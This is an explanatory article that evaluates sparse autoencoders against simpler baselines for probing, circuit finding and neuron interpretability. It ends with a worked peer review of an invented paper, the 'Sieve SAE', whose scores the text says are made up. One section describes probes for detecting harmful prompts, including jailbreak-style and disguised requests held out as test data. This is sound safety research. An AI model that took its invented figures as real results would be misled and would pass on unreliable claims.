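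Another positive result has the same gap. Gallifant and colleagues reported that SAE probes beat baselines on safety-related datasets after several changes, including pooling over tokens, but their baselines read only a single token. Kantamneni and colleagues tested another of these changes, reducing each latent to on or off, and found no significant benefit.

### Finding mistakes in the data

SAEs also seemed useful for checking datasets, but logistic regression trained on the faulty labels flagged many of the same examples. One SAE latent responded to ungrammatical text, and many sentences where it didn't match the label in CoLA, a well-known grammar dataset, turned out to be mislabelled. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the vote contradicted 25% of the labels.

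The single latent was much more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, but the two had about the same accuracy over all the sentences. If the latent leads by 0.30 on the quarter of sentences with wrong labels, it has to trail by about 0.10 on the other three quarters. Logistic regression probably learns some of the annotators' mistakes because it has many weights to fit, while a single latent has almost nothing to adjust. The latent could help someone who suspects systematic errors in their labels, though they would lose accuracy where the labels are right.

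The task in a second dataset was to tell human writing from ChatGPT's. One of the best latents was for full stops, which led the researchers to discover that the ChatGPT texts usually ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They also exposed this flaw in the dataset by running the ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, where it was most active on punctuation. A practical advantage of the SAE was that descriptions of its latents were already online.

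In a post about the paper, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers call its results "substantially more negative" for SAEs than those they had published a few months earlier.

### Harmful requests in disguise

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of SAEs on a practical task, detecting prompts that ask for something harmful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to do this using the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They reasoned that if SAEs were a real advance, SAEs should already come close to simple methods on at least one task that people outside interpretability care about.

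The 3,850 test prompts came from different sources than the 4,046 training examples, and the harmful ones used jailbreaks that weren't in the training set. Both sets also included harmless prompts that contained a harmful request. In training, these prompts asked the model to count the words in the request, for example, while in the test they asked it to rewrite the request in capitals or give synonyms for its key words. A probe that only detected alarming vocabulary would wrongly classify these prompts as harmful.

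| Probe | Training data | New prompts of the same kind | Shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, on activations | fits | nearly perfect | nearly perfect |
| One SAE latent | fails to fit | much worse | much worse |
| About 20 SAE latents | fits | good | distinctly worse |

The public Gemma Scope SAEs had not been trained on the model's own replies in conversation, so the researchers tried to make the comparison fairer by fine-tuning them on chat data and also training new ones from scratch. Both helped about equally, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. The SAE latents had also revealed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as final brackets, which the team removed before the comparison. This worked against the SAEs, because the linear probe benefited from a clean-up they had made possible, although the team thinks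 it could have found the differences in other ways.

A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations gave the most informative result. The probe could use all the latents, yet it did significantly worse on shifted prompts than the same probe trained on the original activations. The SAE had evidently lost information that matters for recognising harmful intent. Anyone who proposes an SAE for detection can easily run this check to tell whether poor performance comes from a bad choice of latents or from information the SAE lost.

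The team decided to give fundamental SAE research lower priority. Besides their own results, Smith and colleagues cite those of Kantamneni and colleagues, the AxBench results on steering, and a study by Farrell and colleagues in which SAEs did worse than simpler methods at removing dangerous knowledge. They say they still use SAEs, especially for exploring puzzling behaviour. They advise people who continue to work on SAEs to spend less effort on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more on known defects such as absorption.

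### What a better SAE would have changed

Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that sparse probing doesn't test the quality of an SAE, because even a perfect one, with a latent for every concept in the model, might not give probes that generalise better. He argued that the experiments tested the broader idea that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and that this idea may be false. Kantamneni and colleagues concede much the same point when they write that a basis of the model's true features might offer only a mild advantage.

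In the exchange that Marks posted, a member of the DeepMind team answered that a narrow loss would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggests that the SAE lacks the right concepts. Marks's objection is a good one against the probe with 20 latents. If a model has no single concept of harmful intent and the linear probe adds up hundreds of weak clues, 20 perfect latents would fail too. But the objection doesn't explain why the probe on the reconstruction also did worse, since it had no limit on latents.

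Marks would rather test SAEs on tasks where a person uses their understanding of the latents. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method, called SHIFT. Given a biased classifier, such as one that guesses professions partly from gender, a person looks through the latents it relies on and switches off those irrelevant to the task. This needs no labelled examples that separate gender from profession, and ordinary probes have no obvious way to remove the bias without them. Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the texts also works well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed and is less confident that SHIFT would work on a harder one, but still thinks that this kind of problem favours interpretability.

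SAEs have beaten baselines in some cases. Karvonen and colleagues, in work separate from SAEBench, found that when labelled data were scarce, switching off SAE latents was better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text). Smith and colleagues consider such cases niche, because a concept like "this is a regular expression" is probably easy for an SAE to capture. They see more promise in using SAEs to generate hypotheses about texts, the use that Peng and colleagues defend.

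### Were neuron circuits really so large?

The second claimed advantage of SAEs was in finding circuits. *Sparse Feature Circuits* argued that circuits made of neurons or attention heads are hard to interpret and therefore unsuitable for many uses, while circuits made of SAE latents have interpretable units. In its comparisons, SAE circuits also appeared far smaller than neuron circuits. If the circuit for a behaviour needs a hundred latents but thousands of neurons, an SAE is worth training even when it is no better as a detector.

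*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026; first released by the research organisation Transluce in November 2025) retested the claim about size. It kept the tasks, measures and much of the code of *Sparse Feature Circuits* but changed two things about the neuron baseline.

The first was the meaning of "neuron". Each layer of a transformer contains a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which computes a list of neuron activations h and multiplies it by a matrix:

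m = W_down h

The MLP adds its output m to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons treated the entries of m as neurons, while Arora and colleagues used the entries of h, the activations. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 2 and its column of W_down is (0.5, −1, 1.5). It adds (1, −2, 3) to m, so describing its effect takes one entry of h but three entries of m. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model they tested, a single neuron can change all 4,096 entries of m.

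The model also applies a nonlinear function to each neuron (each entry of h) separately, but not to the individual entries of the output m. This encourages the model to represent meaningful quantities in single neurons during training.

The second change was the attribution method, which estimates how much each unit matters so that the researcher can keep the top ones. *Sparse Feature Circuits* used integrated gradients. For a unit with value v on the original sentence and v′ on a contrasting one, the score is

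(v − v′) × average gradient at several points between v′ and v

Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which multiplies v − v′ by a single gradient from a simplified copy of the model. The copy freezes the attention weights and treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a constant. For example, the activation function SiLU turns x into x × σ(x), where σ(x) is a number between 0 and 1. At x = 2, the output is 1.76. The true gradient there is 1.09, and multiplying it by x gives 2.18, which is too high. Freezing σ(2) at 0.88 makes the gradient 0.88, and multiplying that by x gives exactly 1.76. RelP needs one backward pass, while their integrated gradients needed ten. They used the copy only to rank the units and ran all the circuit tests on the original model.

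### Measuring the circuits

The tasks test subject-verb agreement. Given "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher logit than "is", and harder versions put other nouns between the subject and the verb. The measure m is the logit of the right verb minus that of the wrong one. To test a circuit, the researchers set every unit outside it to its average over the dataset and compute the same fraction f as the MIB benchmark, here called faithfulness. They then average the circuit's units instead, leave the others unchanged, and compute the fraction again. This second value is called completeness, and it should be 0, because the units outside a complete circuit can't do the task without it. Suppose m is 4 for the full model, 0.5 with every unit averaged, 3.65 with only the circuit and 0.85 without it. Faithfulness is (3.65 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5) = 0.9 and completeness is (0.85 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5)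 = 0.1.

With integrated gradients, circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs with similar scores. That closed most of the gap to SAEs, though the SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which closed the remaining gap. RelP also helped SAEs on MLP outputs slightly, but it didn't help SAEs on the residual stream. Because the researchers changed one thing at a time, they could show that the choice of activations mattered far more than the attribution method.

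On these tasks, SAE circuits have no size advantage over neuron circuits. This result is more convincing because the rules let an SAE circuit include the SAE's reconstruction error as a node, which can carry whatever the latents missed, while neuron circuits need no such node. However, the main tests used a public set of SAEs, Llama Scope, at a single width, and better SAEs might give smaller circuits. Additional tests with Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope agreed with the main result, but the abstract's statement that "MLP neurons are as sparse a feature basis as SAEs" is still broad for evidence from four versions of one grammatical task.

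The number of neurons in a circuit also doesn't measure how easy the circuit is to interpret. When the researchers selected connections instead of neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness. The first limitation they list is that a full circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Their case study asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer, the model should get from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin. The automatic method found 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", matching groups that Anthropic had found in another model with a more elaborate learned dictionary. Changing a group's strength altered the model's top answer as expected for five of the six groups. Changing just one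 neuron in the "say a capital" group switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 such questions. This is good evidence that readable, influential neurons exist. But the study doesn't show how readable the other 234 are, and it didn't score SAE latents on the same question.

### How readable is a typical neuron?

Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for neurons that mix unrelated concepts. The essay counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate poles, so a neuron whose activation is positive for French and negative for tennis has two clean poles. In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained.

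In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started rated about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. Comparing that figure with the 90% doesn't measure progress, because the models, the tools, the unit and the standard all changed in between. Cammarata shows how much the standard matters with a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This could be counted as one job or two, and Cammarata counts it as a single branching concept. Cammarata also calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against putting too much weight on the 90%. Using that figure against SAEs would require running the same audit on SAE latents.

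*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic in November, examines what a neuron adds to the model's output, whereas most earlier work examined the inputs that activate it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel and for questions about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The two topics are unrelated, but the neuron has the same effect on the output in both cases.

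They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a much weaker finding than 99% of neurons having one meaning, since a neuron could still contribute different concepts one at a time, on different occasions. They also don't claim that single neurons store facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts.

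### Few neurons for one task, many for all of them

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, supports the idea that only strong activations matter. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also had a judge predict from a neuron's description whether it would be active in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time, but the test was easy because the alternatives were random passages. They state that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

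These results all came from one model. Within weeks, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. For each model, the group measured how many neurons must be kept on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with model size in the three other families of ordinary models. The original 7.8% figure had left out an expert that is active on every token. With that expert included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons.

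The counts of 200 and 286,000 neurons are compatible because they come from different tests. The 200-neuron circuit has to preserve one preference between two verbs, and the neurons outside it keep their average values. The 286,000 neurons are needed to preserve the prediction of every token in ordinary text when all the other neurons are set to zero. The group also kept the strongest neurons, which may not be the most important, so fewer might be enough with a better ranking.

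SAEs may still have an advantage at this second job. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so 286,000 neurons come to about 4,600 per layer, while an SAE describes a layer's activations with perhaps a hundred latents. This comparison is unfair because it ignores the information SAEs lose. A fair one would replace every layer's activations with SAE reconstructions at once and count the latents needed to stay within the same 2.9%.

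Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by their descriptions and effects, without labels, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword and similarity search but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples, which is consistent with the earlier results on detection. Steering with the neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. A new SAE that is meant to work without labels should therefore be compared with the model's own neurons, which need no training.

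### Baselines in the wrong coordinates

Researchers made the same mistake in the pooling and circuit comparisons. Bricken and colleagues max-pooled each entry of the activation, and the earlier circuit comparisons counted each entry of the MLP's output as a neuron. Both applied an operation that makes sense for SAE latents to entries that have no meaning by themselves. The baselines looked fair because they were treated the same way as the SAEs. SAEBench's comparison of SAE latents with single entries of the residual stream has the same weakness, so we learn little about an SAE when it beats that baseline.

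DeepMind's case shows it is also a mistake to assume that an SAE with good reconstruction and readable latents has kept the information needed for a task. Explained variance doesn't show whether that information was lost, because a direction that matters for detecting harmful intent may account for very little of the variance.

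## A worked review of an invented submission

In this example, a reviewer receives a conference paper about the Sieve SAE. The paper, the method, the public SAE it is compared with and their scores are all invented. Any figure credited to a named study is real.

The Sieve SAE adds one step after the encoder, which switches off any latent whose direction overlaps strongly with that of a more active latent. According to the abstract, it is "more interpretable" than existing SAEs and reconstructs activations better, without worsening other measures. The authors trained it on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared it with a public JumpReLU SAE from another group. Both have about 65,000 latents. An appendix includes a version without the new step.

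| | Sieve SAE | Public SAE | Sieve SAE without the new step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.860 | 0.840 | 0.854 |
| Explained variance | 0.800 | 0.770 | 0.790 |
| sae-probes accuracy, k = 5 | 0.780 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| L0 | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| Training tokens | 2 billion | 500 million | 2 billion |
| Settings tried | 20 | unknown | 5 |

Every score comes from one training run and one evaluation.

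### Applying the checks

On SAEBench's interpretability score, which uses 14 passages per latent, a gain of 0.02 means that the judge made one fewer mistake for every three or four latents. This is a much smaller claim than "more interpretable", but the gain isn't trivial. When Chanin replaced a public Gemma SAE with one that had random weights and the same L0, the score fell from 0.790 to 0.694. A gain of 0.02 is about a fifth of that drop.

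The score doesn't use the decoder, so it can't support the claim in the paper's discussion that the latents are "closer to the model's true features". It also depends entirely on a language model's judgement. ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for the main conferences on language processing, lists unvalidated evaluation by language models among the common problems in papers. The authors could address this problem by having two people repeat the judge's task on 50 latents.

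The submission has no random control. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the soft-frozen decoder lowered this score by only 0.02, the same size as the gain the submission claims. All three controls for both designs would require six more SAEs. A reviewer should ask for them only if the authors want to keep the sentence about true features.

The two SAEs in the main comparison also differ in L0. The public release includes a second SAE with an L0 of 140 and an explained variance of 0.810. Interpolating between the public SAEs on a logarithmic scale gives an explained variance of 0.791 at an L0 of 100, which shrinks the Sieve SAE's lead in reconstruction from 0.030 to 0.009. The mismatch probably hurt the Sieve SAE in the interpretability comparison, because a lower L0 often improves the interpretability score.

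The Sieve SAE trained on four times as many tokens, so it used about four times the compute. It was also the best of 20 settings, judged by the interpretability score itself. With Chanin's standard deviation of 0.004 for evaluation noise, picking the best setting could alone add 1.87 × 0.004, or about 0.007, to its score.

The result in the appendix weakens the submission's case even more. Without the new step, the SAE still scores 0.854, so the step seems to account for only 0.006 of the 0.020 gap. The rest must come from another difference between the two groups' SAEs, such as the training text or the longer training.

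The full lead of 0.020 is above the 0.016 needed for a reliable difference between two SAEs with one evaluation each. But that threshold assumes that nobody picked either score from a larger set, and without the 0.007 the lead is only 0.013. For the new step alone, the 95% interval is 0.006 ± 0.016, or −0.010 to 0.022, so the step may do nothing or may account for the whole gain.

The reconstruction result is firmer. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found a standard deviation of 0.001 in explained variance over three seeds at this layer. The new step's lead of 0.010 exceeds the threshold of 4.303 × √2 × 0.001, or about 0.006, which allows for the standard deviation being estimated from only three runs.

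The reviewer should also ask whether the authors scored the public SAE themselves. Chanin gave one SAE a score of 0.820 with the standard evaluation and 0.790 with a reduced one that sampled 200 latents instead of 1,000. Chanin attributes the difference to the reduced evaluation, although a smaller sample shouldn't lower an average by itself. Whatever the cause, changing the evaluation changed the score by more than the gain in the submission.

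Finally, the authors tested one layer of one model, and small leads often don't carry over to other layers or models. In the three-seed results of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, BatchTopK beat JumpReLU by 0.017 on one-latent sparse probing at layer 12 of Gemma, but JumpReLU led by 0.007 at layer 19 and by 0.032 on Llama 3 8B. All three leads are well within the noise, so authors who tested only one of these sites could have named either method the winner, depending on the site.

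### The check that changes the verdict most

Comparing the Sieve SAE with its own reduced version changes the verdict more than any other check. Before that comparison, a reviewer could reasonably think that the new design was slightly better and that the test needed more seeds. Afterwards, the reviewer has little evidence that the design matters. Training the Sieve SAE ten more times and comparing it with the same public SAE wouldn't help, because that would only give a more precise measurement of a difference that may come from the training data.

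If the authors had trained their own baseline on the same data from the start, the noise check would have mattered most.

### Four verdicts

A reviewer can give each claim one of four verdicts. The submission contains an example of each if we add an appendix result showing that the new step cut the measured overlap between latents active on the same token by more than half.

| Verdict | Claim in the submission | Reason |
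|---|---|---|
| Supported | The new step stops overlapping latents from being active together | The authors measured this directly, with and without the step |
| Supported for a narrower claim | The Sieve SAE reconstructs activations better | True by about 0.01, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and an L0 of 100 |
| Undecided without a named experiment | The Sieve SAE is more interpretable | Needs repeated training runs with and without the step, on the same data |
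| Contradicted | The gains come at no cost to other measures | sae-probes accuracy fell by 0.020, and evaluation noise explains at most about 0.008 |

A reviewer who gives the third verdict has to name the experiment, because the authors can't act on "more evidence is needed." This verdict is also right when a gain is too small to distinguish from noise.

One run is enough for the last verdict because "no cost" is false if the SAE the paper recommends has a clear cost. One run is not enough for the third verdict because "more interpretable" is a claim about the design, so it has to hold for SAEs that nobody has trained yet.

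### What the missing experiments would cost

An SAE of about this width takes roughly 12 hours to train on an A100, according to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, if it trains on 500 million tokens. A thorough comparison has two methods, five sparsity levels, three seeds and two sites:

2 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 60 runs, and 60 × 12 = 720 hours

At $2 an hour, that is $1,440, or 30 days for someone with one GPU. There are much cheaper designs:

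| Design | Runs | Hours | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 60 | 720 | |
| Five sparsity levels with one seed each, plus two more seeds at one level, at both sites | 28 | 336 | Seed variation at the other four levels |
| One sparsity level, with three seeds at the first site and one at the second | 8 | 96 | The curves, and any measure of noise at the second site |
| New evaluations of the existing SAEs | 0 | a few | Anything about retraining |

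*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used a design similar to the second, with one seed for its main sweeps and three at an L0 of 160. The saving depends on assuming that scores vary between seeds about as much at an L0 of 80 as at 160.

The eight-run design is enough for the Sieve SAE because the undecided claim concerns interpretability at one L0, where repeating seeds helps more than adding sparsity levels. Training both versions on 500 million tokens would also match the public SAE's data. If the authors insisted on 2 billion tokens, the same eight runs would take about 384 hours.

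Before asking for an experiment, a reviewer should work out how small a difference it could detect. With three runs per version, the difference between versions has to exceed 2.27 times the standard deviation between runs. A gain of 0.02 would be detectable if that standard deviation were below about 0.009. A gain of 0.006 would require a standard deviation below 0.003, and the evaluation noise alone is larger than that.

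If the runs had a standard deviation of 0.008, confirming a gain of 0.006 would take 15 runs of each version, or 360 hours, and would still miss a true gain of that size about half the time. That isn't a good use of GPU time. If three runs don't show a clear gain, the authors should drop the claim about interpretability and keep the one about reconstruction.

### A sample request

ICML asks reviewers for around three to five numbered questions whose answers could change their evaluation, with an explanation of how. A request for this submission could read:

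> The paper shows clearly that the new step reduces overlap between active latents. My main doubt is whether it also makes latents easier to describe, because the version without it already scores 0.854. First, could you score all three SAEs five more times, drawing new latents each time? This needs no training, and if the lead over the public SAE disappears, the abstract shouldn't mention it. Second, could you train the SAE three times with the step and three times without it, on the same 500 million tokens at an L0 of 100? A lead of more than 2.27 standard deviations would convince me that the step helps at this layer. Third, could you either add one run of each version at layer 19 or limit the title and abstract to layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B? Finally, could you report the 0.020 fall in accuracy on sae-probes in the abstract, or explain why it doesn't matter? I am not asking for more sparsity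 levels or architectures, because the paper's claims don't depend on them.

The first question specifies new latents because error bars from a fixed set would make the comparison look more precise than it is. When Chanin rescored the same 1,000 latents of a Gemma SAE each time, the standard deviation was 0.002, half of what it was with freshly drawn latents.

### What the conferences require

None of the main machine learning conferences requires a paper to beat the best existing method. The ICLR 2026 reviewer guide says that a lack of state-of-the-art results is not by itself grounds for rejection. ACL Rolling Review says the same, as long as the paper doesn't claim such results. The NeurIPS 2026 guidelines say that originality doesn't require a new method, and that new insight from evaluating existing methods is equally valuable.

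The rules are stricter about whether the authors support the claims they do make. ICML has reviewers rate soundness separately from significance and holds high-impact ideas to the same standard of soundness as modest ones. ACL Rolling Review warns against poorly tuned baselines and against reporting the best result from an unknown number of trials. ICLR's guide includes a sample review that recommends rejection partly because the authors ran too few trials, apparently hadn't tuned a baseline, and used the same step size for every method.

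NeurIPS covers error bars and compute in a checklist that authors attach to their papers. According to the copy in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, authors should report error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests at least for the main claims, and state what varied between runs. The Sieve paper's "± 0.004" falls short of that standard because the authors don't say whether they retrained the SAE or only rescored it.

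Under the checklist, a paper should also report the compute used by each run and in total, and whether the project used more than the reported experiments did, for example in failed experiments. An honest answer would help a reader estimate how many trials were run to get a result. But the requirement is weak in practice. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* answers "yes" and gives the hours per SAE without a total, and under the NeurIPS handbook's guidance to reviewers, answering "no" is typically not grounds for rejection.

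Reviewers can ask for experiments, within limits. ICLR says new experiments should be limited in scope and validate results already in the paper. ACL Rolling Review counts a missing experiment as a weakness only if the claim needs it, and expects the reviewer to explain why. NeurIPS lets authors report new results in their replies but not revise the paper, and it bases its decision on the original submission. ICLR's 2027 rules instead raise the page limit from 9 to 10 during the discussion to make room for new results.

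Time is another limit. ICML's 2026 discussion period lasted two weeks. With one GPU, the eight-run design takes four days, the 28-run design would take the full two weeks, and the full comparison would take longer than that.

The conferences also differ on which work a paper has to be compared with. ICLR excuses authors from comparing their work with papers that exist only as preprints. NeurIPS treats preprints like any other paper, and for 2026 it excused only work that appeared online after March 1. New SAE designs usually appear first as preprints, so criticizing a submission for leaving one out could be fair at NeurIPS but unfair at ICLR.

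### Do such demands favour rich laboratories?

A company can run 60 SAEs for a paper, but a student with one GPU can't. New methods are also often badly tuned at first, so requiring them to beat mature methods would eliminate some that might have become better with more work. Reviewers make this worse when they ask for every experiment they can think of.

But lax standards favour rich laboratories too. If nobody asks how many settings were tried, a group that can afford 50 trials gains an expected 2.25 standard deviations by picking the best, while a student with five trials gains 1.16. Reporting the number of trials requires no extra experiments from the student, rescoring existing SAEs takes little compute, and narrowing a title takes little work.

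The number of training runs the authors need also depends on what they claim. To present the sieve step as a new idea, they need to explain why overlapping latents are a problem and show that the step reduces the overlap. Two training runs, or 24 hours, could be enough for a first demonstration, and losing to BatchTopK on some benchmark wouldn't refute the idea. They need a strong baseline and repeated runs only if they claim in the abstract that their method is "more interpretable than existing SAEs".

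This answer is not fully satisfying, because modest claims may be harder to publish. ICML lets reviewers give a "weak accept" to a technically solid paper with limited evaluation, but tells them to use that rating sparingly. NeurIPS has a "Concept & Feasibility" category for ideas too large to validate in one paper, but reserves it for highly novel work that could change how people approach a class of problems. A new step in an SAE's encoder is unlikely to qualify. Authors therefore still have a reason to call a method "more interpretable" even when the results in their appendix don't support it.

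Reviewers can reduce that incentive by recommending acceptance for sound papers with narrow claims. For the Sieve SAE, they would recommend a paper about reducing overlap between latents, with a small gain in reconstruction at one layer and a known loss in concept detection, even if the authors never run the eight SAEs.
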